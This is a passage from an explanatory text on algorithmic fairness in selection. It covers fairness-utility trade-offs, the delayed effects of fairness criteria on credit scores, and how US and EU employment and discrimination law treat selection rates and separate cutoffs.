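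With lotteries, the frontier here is a straight line along which each one-point cut in the gap lowers utility by 0.6. At λ = 0.6 every mixture along it therefore ties, and at any other λ the selector chooses one end. The penalty can't single out a gap of 10 points, so it is simpler to impose that limit directly.

Some selectors cannot use lotteries, perhaps because they must give each applicant a reason. They can find the missing rule by minimizing the larger of two weighted shortfalls instead of their sum. Suppose one weighted shortfall is half the utility lost relative to 388 and the other is the gap. The three rules then score 20, 10 and 14, so this method selects the second rule, which has the lowest score.

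### Combining two fairness criteria

The choice between a sum and a maximum also arises when a selector combines violations of demographic parity and equality of opportunity into one penalty. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the first version of the Norwegian admissions work, describes both options.

Suppose the selector in the five-score example can narrow the gaps only by rejecting people from group A who score 0.5, and λ is high enough that the selector's best option is to minimise the penalty.

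| Rejected from A | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates | Sum | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 172 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With the sum as the penalty, the selector rejects 200 people, which meets demographic parity but leaves a gap in true positive rates. With the maximum, it rejects 172 and keeps both gaps under 3 points. Changing the weights in the sum would not produce this compromise, because the selector would still reject either 140 or 200 people. But the maximum depends only on the larger gap, so a selector with a large gap in selection rates does not reduce its penalty by narrowing a slightly smaller gap in true positive rates.

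Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, compared the maximum and the sum on data from 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, with simulated premiums. They wanted men and women with the same features to have the same chance of a high-risk label and the same expected benefit, which differs from equality of opportunity as defined here. At almost identical revenue, measured inequality in benefits was 0.18 with the maximum and 0.48 with the sum. Inequality in labels was slightly lower with the sum (0.00 against 0.03).

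Another option is to impose both criteria as separate constraints. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) does this for demographic parity and equalized odds under the name "Combined Parity". When the outcome is yes-or-no and base rates differ between groups, a useful rule can satisfy both only if the constraints allow some tolerance.

### Training with a constraint, step by step

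A selector often has a training program that can only minimize mistakes. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, show how to make such a program respect a fairness constraint by changing how much each mistake counts. For demographic parity, the constraints say that no group's selection rate may be above or below the overall rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The method has five steps:

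1. Give each constraint its own penalty weight, all equal at first.
2. Convert these weights into a charge for selecting or rejecting each person in the training data.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to minimize the total charge.
4. Measure its selection rates, raise the weights on the constraints it violates relative to the others, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when neither a different classifier nor different weights would change the total by more than a small preset amount. The final rule picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant.

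Mathematically, this is a game between two players, one choosing classifiers to minimise the total and the other choosing weights to maximise it. Their choices, averaged over many rounds, settle near an equilibrium, which gives the most accurate rule that meets the constraints on the training data, to within the preset amount.

If two groups are the same size and the current classifier selects too many people from group A, the weights might add 0.1 to the penalty for selecting anyone in group A and subtract 0.1 from the penalty for group B.

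| Person | Charge for selecting | Charge for rejecting | How much a mistake counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Group A, unqualified | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Group B, qualified | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Group B, unqualified | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The training program needs only the last column and the outcomes. Given everyone's group and true chance of being qualified, it would use cutoffs of 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B, instead of 0.5 for both. The finished classifier can run without an applicant's group, but it can then shift the groups' selection rates only through features that correlate with group.

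The method also handles equality of opportunity and equalized odds, but not predictive parity or calibration, because those compare people grouped by the rule's own output. A selector who does not want a lottery can try a range of weights and keep the single classifier that best balances accuracy and fairness. Demographic parity with two groups requires varying one weight. With four groups there are three, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too many to search.

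They tested the method on data about income, reoffending, law school graduates and Dutch occupations. In all four datasets, the error rate varied much less than the unfairness did. Most methods could remove most of the gap with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, which had the largest relative rise in errors. Adjusting the cutoffs of a finished score, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, also removed the gaps but sometimes caused more errors.

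### Which rules are on the frontier

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe the rules on the frontier without assuming any particular training method. In their model, each combination of decision and outcome has one value for the selector and another for the person concerned. They measure unfairness using only each group's average benefit, taken over all its members, only those with a given outcome, or only those who received a given decision. This definition covers demographic parity, equality of opportunity and predictive parity, along with aims such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

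Their main theorem is that every rule on the frontier uses one cutoff per group, applied to the chance of being qualified. The proof extends the swapping argument behind the earlier threshold results. If a group's rule is not a cutoff, the selector can change its decisions about two kinds of people in that group to raise utility without changing the group's average benefit. The theorem covers partial fairness as well as exact equality, but only one measure of unfairness at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds.

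A cutoff rule in this theorem may select everyone *below* the cutoff. That can happen when the measure is precision, as Baumann and colleagues had found, or when selection helps people with a high chance of being qualified and harms those with a low chance. It never happens under demographic parity, where selection counts as an equal benefit for everyone.

In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, selection is worth 1 to a qualified person and −1 to an unqualified one, like a treatment that saves the sick and injures the healthy. The selector gains 1 from a qualified person and loses 0.5 on an unqualified one, so without a fairness requirement it selects anyone whose chance of being qualified exceeds 1/3. Group 1 benefits more on average. To narrow the difference, the selector first lowers group 1's cutoff, which adds people whom selection harms. Once it has selected everyone in group 1, it can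 reduce that group's benefit further only by rejecting people who would gain.

The selector then starts by rejecting the people most likely to be qualified. Rejecting someone who is certainly qualified removes 1 unit of benefit, and the selector loses 1. Rejecting someone with a 60% chance of being qualified removes 0.2 units, and the selector loses 0.4, or 2 per unit of benefit. In the example, the best rule selects from the bottom of group 1 whenever the permitted difference in average benefit is below 0.18.

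No doctor should treat patients this way. The selector could prevent this by requiring that nobody lose a place to a less suitable member of the same group, but it would then earn less at the same measured level of fairness. The example shows that penalising differences in benefit is risky without checking how the selector reduces them.

Wilms and Heitz also compared their cutoffs with an existing training method on American income data. That method had no access to group membership, but when it reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 percentage points, its decisions resembled those from a separate, blurred cutoff for each group. A penalty can thus produce different treatment by group even when the rule does not explicitly specify it.

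### Measured trade-offs

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with limited places. They chose 500 people for mental health outreach in a Kansas county, 10,000 Salvadoran students at risk of dropping out, and 1,000 school fundraising projects in need of help, and ranked Californian housing for safety inspections. Before adjustment, true positive rates differed between groups by 50% to 250%. The researchers used data from one period to set a separate cutoff for each group, aiming to equalise these rates, and tested the cutoffs on a later period. The gaps shrank substantially, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme.

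More recent results also show small losses, though not always on the same measure. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Of the lender's borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within a year. The study measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who did not default ranks above a randomly chosen one who did. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

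| Model | AUC | Disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model to predict well while preventing a second model from guessing people's group from its predictions. Reweighing changes how much each past case counts so that group and outcome are unrelated in the training data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. The lender could therefore have a model that was fairer and more accurate than plain logistic regression, although less accurate than the unconstrained neural network.

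In Bian and colleagues' second dataset, 335 students had applied to an entrepreneurship programme with 179 places. The policy that maximized later work in start-ups achieved an expected rate of 23%. A policy that treated men and women with the same features much more alike achieved 22%, but one that treated them exactly alike achieved only 15%. The dataset is small, but it suggests that the last step to exact equality can lower the expected rate far more than the steps before it.

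### Why the losses can be small

The people who gain or lose places are usually close to the cutoff, so each changed decision loses the selector little. If applicants are spread evenly around the cutoff, the total loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so halving the gap causes only a quarter of the loss that removing it would. The five-score example doesn't show this because nobody scores within 0.1 of the cutoff.

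Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two further reasons for their results. One is that their models predicted about equally well for each group, so equalizing true positive rates required only small changes. This fits the much larger losses in Hardt and colleagues' credit-score study, where predictions were worse for minority groups. The other is that places were scarce, and qualified people are common on both sides of a high cutoff. The second reason is less convincing, since Goethals and colleagues found the largest losses at low selection rates in four of six datasets.

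Real models also start below the frontier, so equalizing true positive rates can sometimes raise their precision. This could not happen with perfect scores and a fixed number of places. In Rodolfa and colleagues' first experiment, precision changed by an average of −0.06 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it probably rose for many of the models. When scores contain errors, a fairness adjustment can correct some of those errors by chance or because the model had underrated one group.

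The choice of measure can also hide a loss. In the five-score example at c = 0.4, demographic parity with fewer places for group A reduces utility by 5.9%, but the share of correct decisions stays at exactly 72% and precision rises from 68% to 72%. The scores are the same, so AUC does not change. A lender who wants to know what a constraint costs needs an estimate in money, which AUC cannot provide.

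These results do not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the theorems concern satisfying several criteria at once and these studies usually enforce only one. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, applied Agarwal and colleagues' method to the COMPAS data with demographic parity as the constraint. The gap in selection rates fell from 19.4 to 4.1 points, while the error rate rose only from 31.6% to 32.9%. The gap in precision, which the method did not constrain, grew from 7.5 to 16.1 points.

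## What each criterion does to the selected group later

Being selected can change a person's prospects. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. A lender that meets a fairness criterion by lending to people likely to default may therefore harm the group it meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens.

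### The outcome curve

Their model covers a single round of decisions. A selected person's score rises by G points if they succeed and falls by L points if they fail, while a rejected person's score stays the same on average. Someone with a chance r of success can therefore expect a change of

rG − (1 − r)L

The expected change in score is positive when r is above L/(G + L). In Liu and colleagues' credit example, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

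The outcome curve plots the average change in a group's score against the group's selection rate. A threshold rule takes the strongest applicants first, so each further person selected adds less to the average change than the one before. The curve climbs, levels off and then falls, usually below zero. A rule causes improvement if the group's average score rises, stagnation if it stays the same and decline if it falls.

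The table shows the curve for group B in the five-score example, treating each applicant's score as the chance of repayment. The changes are in credit-score points.

| Lowest chance of repayment selected | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected change for a borrower with that chance | +52.5 | +7.5 | −37.5 | −82.5 | −127.5 |
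| Average change across group B | +5.25 | +6.75 | −0.75 | −25.5 | −51 |

Group B does best at a selection rate of 30%, and its average score declines once the rate passes 48%.

### What decides between improvement and decline

A selector with no fairness requirement cannot cause decline if its break-even chance c is at least L/(G + L), because everyone it selects can then expect a higher score. Liu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because defaults cost lenders so much. It would fail for a lender that charged enough interest to break even at a 50% chance of repayment, because some of its profitable loans would lower the borrower's expected score.

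Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each cause improvement, stagnation or decline. Either one helps a group if it raises the group's selection rate moderately from a level below the peak of the curve, and causes decline if it raises the rate too far. Decline is most likely when the group is small, because the selector then loses little by lowering its standard for that group, much less than it would by turning away good applicants from the large one.

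Suppose group A has 15,000 applicants, with the same score distribution as before, and group B still has 1,000. The table shows what happens to group B with a cautious lender (c = 0.8) and a less cautious one (c = 0.68).

| Rule | Selection rate at c = 0.8 | Average change | Selection rate at c = 0.68 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 10% | +5.25 | 30% | +6.75 |
| Equality of opportunity | 17% | +5.80 | 45% | +1.02 |
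| Demographic parity | 20% | +6.00 | 50% | −0.75 |

The cautious lender refuses people with a 70% chance of repayment, who would gain from a loan on average, so both criteria help group B. The other lender already accepts everyone who can expect to gain. Any further loans lower group B's average score, and demographic parity requires more of them than equality of opportunity does.

Liu and colleagues prove that equality of opportunity is safer than demographic parity for the lower-scoring group under three conditions. The two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with one shifted downwards; the chance of success rises linearly with the score; and selecting everyone above the lower group's average does not reduce that group's average score. Under these conditions, demographic parity lowers the group's average score while equality of opportunity raises it, for some range of group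 sizes. Whenever demographic parity raises the average, equality of opportunity does too.

The reverse can also occur. Liu and colleagues report finding such cases but give no general condition for them. Suppose half of group A has a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 10% chance. In group B, 40% of people have a 90% chance and the rest a 20% chance. At c = 0.68 and with the same group sizes, the lender accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B. Demographic parity raises group B's rate to 50%, and its average score still rises by 10.5 points. Under equality of opportunity, the lender has to match group A's true positive rate of 90% by accepting 76% of group B, including 360 people with only a 20% chance of repaying. Group B's average score then falls by 16.8 points, because the score is worse at identifying who will repay in group B than in group A.

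Equality of opportunity can also lower the selection rate of the group that already had the lower one, which demographic parity never does. Suppose that 30% of group B has a 90% chance of repaying and the rest has a 10% chance, while group A has its usual five scores. At c = 0.68 the lender selects 30% of group B and 50% of group A, but the true positive rate is higher in group B (79% against 70%). The cheapest way for the lender to equalize the true positive rates is to reject some of the group B applicants with a 90% chance of repaying.

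### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied their model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, keeping only Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. They set the Black share of the population at 18%, and again assumed a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. They then compared two lenders:

- **A default loses four times what a repaid loan earns.** This lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity had about the same effect on them as no requirement, and neither caused decline.
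- **A default loses ten times what a repaid loan earns.** This lender breaks even at 91%. None of the three rules caused decline. A lender this cautious refuses many people who would benefit from a loan, so a fairness criterion has more room to help.

The experiment combines real scores with assumed effects of lending. Like Hardt and colleagues' study, it counts defaults on any account. The model therefore treats defaults that would mostly have happened anyway as effects of the new loan, which probably exaggerates the harm from lending to people with lower scores.

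### When the selector underestimates a group

If a selector underestimates a group's ability, for instance because of biased records, it selects too few of the group's members. Liu and colleagues prove this for the unconstrained rule and demographic parity, and for equality of opportunity under a further condition. The group then starts at a lower selection rate on its true outcome curve, so a fairness criterion can raise that rate by more before doing harm.

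In the example with c = 0.68, suppose the lender underestimates group B's chances by 20 percentage points, so that people with a 70% chance of repaying appear to have a 50% chance. Without a requirement, it accepts only 10% of group B, whose average score rises by 5.25 points. Under demographic parity, it accepts 30% of each group, because accepting more would mean lending to people in group B who appear to have only a 30% chance. Group B's average score then rises by 6.75 points, the most possible, whereas it fell under the same criterion when the estimates were accurate.

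Liu and colleagues propose an alternative to fairness criteria in which a selector that knows the outcome curve chooses the rule that raises the group's average score most, up to a set limit on lost profit. With c = 0.8 and accurate estimates, the lender would accept the 200 people in group B with a 70% chance of repayment, at a loss of 20 in utility. This requires a good estimate of how a loan affects borrowers, which few lenders have.

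### When rejection does harm too

Rejection can leave people worse off. A patient refused treatment may get sicker, and someone refused a loan may lose a chance to build a credit record. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the model by letting rejection lower a person's score.

In their main experiment, rejection lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, repayment raises it by 75 and default lowers it by 150. An applicant is then better off with a loan whenever the chance of repayment is above 44%, instead of 67%. This reverses the ranking of the rules in the example with c = 0.68 and accurate estimates. Group B's average score falls by 28.3 points with no requirement, 26.3 under equality of opportunity and 25.8 under demographic parity. The 50-point drop is an assumption, and Liu and colleagues note that a refused application affects a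 real credit score much less than a default does.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ask whether a fairer rule can be better for the lender when the same people apply again. Applicants just below the break-even point cost the lender little, and those who repay come back as better customers. The researchers simulated this with the 2003 credit scores and measured fairness only by the worse-off group's rejection rate. The most profitable cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. For every rule with a cutoff between about 580 and 655, some fairer rule did at least as well in the second round for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. But this comparison leaves out the lender's losses from extra defaults in the first round.

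When fairness instead meant closing the gap in rejection rates, as demographic parity requires, the lender also raised the cutoff for white applicants. It lost more from turning them away than it gained from lending to more Black applicants.

A lender's predictions can improve after the first round even if borrowers have not benefited. In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that scores could only fall, and only after a default. Lending to more Black applicants lowered their average chance of repayment, but the lender's decisions became more accurate because the lender correctly rejected the people who had defaulted.

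### Groups that respond over many rounds

The simulated admissions office that retrained its policy every year learned about its applicants, but its decisions did not change them. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) studies what happens when each round of decisions affects who is qualified in the next. The people who respond may be a new cohort, such as next year's university applicants. In the model, they react only to the selection rates of qualified and unqualified people in their own group, and both groups react in the same way.

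The selector knows who is qualified and, without a parity requirement, selects exactly those people. It can meet demographic parity by rejecting qualified people from the group with the higher qualification rate (under-acceptance) or by accepting unqualified people from the other group (over-acceptance). The selector prefers over-acceptance if the first group's share of the population, times the gain from accepting a qualified person, exceeds the second group's share times the loss from accepting an unqualified one.

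The choice can matter a great deal in the long run. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. In each round, 90% of qualified people are replaced by someone qualified. Unqualified people are replaced by someone qualified 30% of the time if their group's last selection rate was at least 50%, and 5% of the time otherwise. (The proofs require a smooth change instead of this jump.)

| Rule | Group A: qualified in the long run | Group B: qualified in the long run |
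|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 75% | 33% |
| Demographic parity by under-acceptance | 33% | 33% |
| Demographic parity by over-acceptance | 75% | 75% |

Under-acceptance lowers group A's selection rate below 50%, so fewer of its members become qualified. Over-acceptance raises group B's rate above 50%, so more become qualified.

Mouzannar and colleagues prove part of this pattern for cases where the groups would otherwise settle at different levels and qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified next time. In these cases, under-acceptance equalizes the groups from almost any starting point, but it never raises the selector's long-run utility compared with having no requirement, and may lower it. Over-acceptance may not equalize the groups, but if it does, it never lowers long-run utility. If the groups would have become equal anyway, under-acceptance can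 only reduce utility, and over-acceptance can prevent equality.

Over-acceptance works in the example because a higher selection rate encourages people to become qualified. It could fail if people admitted without enough preparation did badly and this discouraged others. *Quotas for scholarship recipients*, a 2025 paper on university admissions, notes that economic theory gives no clear answer on how affirmative action affects minority students' motivation to build skills before college, but that empirical studies find no clear negative effect.

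Montaseri and Gohari found a similar danger when a regulator penalizes the gap in selection rates. In their model, a person's next qualification level depends on the current level and on whether the selector chose them. If every change of level is possible, the groups become equal over time without any penalty. In one example, however, selection makes people just below the selector's standard more likely to get worse. The two groups are the same size, and at the start 60% of one and 40% of the other are worth selecting. With a linear penalty, the gap fades if λ is below 0.5, and the selector keeps selection rates equal if λ is above 1. Between these values, the selector keeps accepting borderline people from the disadvantaged group, which holds that group back and widens the gap.

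This cannot become permanent if people move at most one level at a time and selection makes them more likely to move up and less likely to move down. Montaseri and Gohari prove that, under these conditions, the groups are equal in the only lasting state. A regulator would therefore need to know whether selection helps borderline applicants before choosing a penalty.

If selection helps them, a selector that values long-term results may also benefit from accepting them. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) study repeated selection in which success raises a person's score, failure lowers it and rejection leaves it unchanged. They measure fairness by the gap between the groups' average scores. In a single round, keeping this gap small can eliminate nearly all of the selector's utility, even if the groups start out almost identical.

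Over many rounds, the selector can instead select everyone whose score it expects to rise, even those it expects to lose money on at first. At c = 0.8 in the five-score example, it expects to lose money at first on people with a 70% chance of repayment. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap and earned more than a policy that maximized utility in each round. One proof that the policy loses little in the long run assumes that failures are rare and that each success cuts the chance of failure by at least two-thirds. The simulation did not meet the second condition, so the result may hold more widely. But the selector itself must also benefit later, and a borrower whose score has improved can go to another bank.

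Gaps can also appear between groups that start out identical. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models a college with places for less than half of the population. The college admits the most promising applicants first and meets equalized odds in every round. Attending makes a person, or their successor in the next generation, much more likely to be promising. Chance alone creates gaps, especially in small populations. These gaps eventually fade, but they last longer when college has a larger effect. If people in the leading group who miss out on college get even a slight boost, perhaps from better-connected friends, the gap becomes permanent.

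## Which criterion employment and lending law tests

American employment law first compares groups' selection rates, as demographic parity does. An employer can then defend unequal rates by showing that its selection rule relates to the job. The law also restricts using a different cutoff for each group, which is the simplest way to equalize the rates. European law has a similar structure. Since 2025 the US federal government has been trying to narrow or abandon the part of the law based on selection rates.

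### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, agencies generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This rule tests for approximate demographic parity, measured as a ratio of selection rates.

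The table applies the rule to the five-score example.

| Selection rule | B's selection rate divided by A's | Meets the four-fifths rule? | True positive rates in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff at 0.5 | 0.71 | No | 87.5% and 75% |
| Common cutoff at 0.3 | 0.89 | Yes | 98.2% and 95.5% |
| Perfect selection | 0.79 | No | 100% and 100% |
| Top 500 from A, and 500 from B by lottery | 1.00 | Yes | 69.6% and 50% |

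The four-fifths rule can flag a selector who makes no mistakes and pass one who ignores qualifications in group B. The ratio of selection rates can also worsen just because there are fewer places, as it did when the cost of each admission rose.

Adverse impact is only a first screen for discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, states that it does not require employers to prefer any group because of a statistical imbalance.

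### The job-relatedness defence

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black people at a higher rate than white people, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

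Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the office that gives legal advice to the federal government, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
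3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The second step brings in qualification. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer can defend a test with data showing that its results predict important parts of the work. In the five-score example, an employer with a common cutoff at 0.5 could do this easily, because the scores are calibrated in both groups, but it would still reject qualified applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A. The defence therefore doesn't require equality of opportunity, under which qualified people in each group have the same chance of selection.

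An employer that meets equality of opportunity may also need the defence. The college in Google's example admits 40% of qualified applicants from each group, but its selection rate for the majority is 58% of its rate for the minority. Title VII protects majority groups too, and an employer with these figures would fall below the four-fifths threshold, though with so few applicants the gap could be due to chance.

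The third step resembles asking whether the employer's rule is on the fairness-utility frontier. At c = 0.4, no other rule based on the five scores is as useful as the common cutoff, so a worker would have to propose using better information. The refinement of group B's scores described earlier would increase utility and raise the ratio from 0.71 to 0.86. An employer could hardly justify refusing it if the information were inexpensive. Real selection models often start below the frontier, so such alternatives may be more common than in this example.

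### What regulators can measure

A regulator that wanted to check for equality of opportunity would face the selective labels problem, because even an employer that has validated its selection test usually has outcome data only for the people it hired.

The data that federal regulators routinely collect do not include selection rates. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has required companies with at least 100 employees to report their workers' sex and race in ten broad job categories. These reports do not cover applicants. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that comparing the racial make-up of different jobs at one company was not enough to establish a disparate-impact claim, because the workers had to identify the practice that caused the difference.

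Regulators may soon have less information. The EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the reports, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). It argued that they are unnecessary for enforcement and that their benefits do not justify the burden on employers.

### Four million applications screened by one vendor

The largest study of real hiring algorithms, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), had data on selection rates but not on outcomes. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

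Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The company then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected, since an average of 2,404 people applied for each position and employers were unlikely to consider those without a recommendation.

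The researchers counted adverse impact only if a group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap was at least 1.96 times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Selection rates of 70% and 50% differ by 9.1 standard errors with 1,000 applicants in each group but by only 1.3 with 20 in each, so the same rates would not count as adverse impact at the smaller employer.

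When the researchers pooled all the applications, every group passed.

| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Share divided by the highest share | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Examining each position separately changed the results. About 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed the screen.

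Pooling can hide such gaps because they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The following invented numbers illustrate this.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
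|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 17% of the positions showed adverse impact against them.

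Bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated hiring tools, report ratios of selection rates. The city's guidance allows a vendor to give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge the data. An audit done this way could miss everything that Bommasani and colleagues found. They recommend measuring each position separately, as US employment guidelines already do. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it covers them.

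The study does not show that the models broke the law, because adverse impact is only the first step of a claim. Stanford HAI's summary nevertheless describes the system as having "discriminated" in the affected positions. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, so they could not calculate true positive rates or tell whether the models were job-related. They also could not tell whether an equally effective alternative existed. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and other vendors' tools may behave differently.

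Outside researchers funded by the vendor, pymetrics, inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The later gaps may have arisen because the people who applied for a particular job differed from those in the training data.

### Separate cutoffs as different treatment

The best rule under either demographic parity or equality of opportunity usually has a different cutoff for each group. To fill 1,200 places under demographic parity, the selector in the five-score example rejects 100 people in group A who score 0.5 and accepts 100 people in group B who score 0.3. If the groups are races or sexes, an American employer that did this would commit disparate treatment.

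The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

An employer may also violate the law by discarding a test because of its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven violated Title VII when it threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. To discard the results lawfully, the city needed strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact, and it lacked that evidence.

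In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Among other things, it objected that the programmes had no clear end point and relied on arbitrary racial categories. The case concerned the Constitution and the law on federally funded programmes, so it did not directly decide what Title VII allows. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless notes the argument that the ruling undermines older decisions that allowed employers some voluntary affirmative action.

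Training a model with a fairness penalty may still count as intentional discrimination, even if the finished model uses one cutoff and doesn't take group membership as an input. The Office of Legal Counsel considers a race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Its opinion does not discuss machine learning, but an employer who raised the penalty's weight, λ, until more Black applicants passed would have trouble naming another purpose. Wilms and Heitz found that a method without access to group membership can act much like separate cutoffs. An employer looking for a test that predicts performance better is in a stronger position, because it has a reason unrelated to race.

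### European law

In the European Union, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. As in the United States, unequal selection rates can suggest unlawful discrimination but do not establish it by themselves.

EU law leaves some room for preferences. Poe and El Mestari describe three cases in which the Court of Justice of the European Union defined its limits:

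- ***Kalanke*.** The German state of Bremen gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in sectors where women were underrepresented. The court rejected this because the priority was unconditional.
- ***Marschall*.** Another German state had a similar rule, but a man could still get the job if his individual merits tipped the balance. The court accepted it, noting that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes.
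- ***Abrahamsson*.** A Swedish university appointed a woman as professor over a man whom its selection board had ranked higher. The court held that EU law does not allow priority for a less qualified candidate, even if the difference is small.

The rule for filling 1,200 places would conflict with *Abrahamsson* if the groups were men and women, because it selects people who score 0.3 over people who score 0.5. At c = 0.4, a selector could instead meet demographic parity by rejecting everyone in group A who scores 0.5 and accepting everyone in group B with the same score. That is closer to the rule in *Kalanke*, since group membership automatically decides every tie.

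Poe and El Mestari conclude that some hiring systems adjusted for demographic parity probably already discriminate unlawfully. Their argument is plausible, but the cases they rely on concerned decisions made by people. The court had also ruled only on preferences based on sex, and scholars disagree about how far the same limits apply to other groups.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes hiring systems as high-risk by default and adds duties for their providers and users. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues expected these duties to apply from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed in late 2025 to delay them. The Act is meant to stop automated decisions from perpetuating historic patterns of discrimination, which favours neither demographic parity nor equality of opportunity.

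### US rules in December 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC adopted a new enforcement plan that follows the order on 4 June 2026, K-12 Dive reported. Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional.

Under the opinion, disparate-impact claims are valid only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Requirements such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job-related. An employer would lose only if its practice had no plausible connection with the work or if it refused an equally effective alternative. The EEOC has submitted for White House review a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

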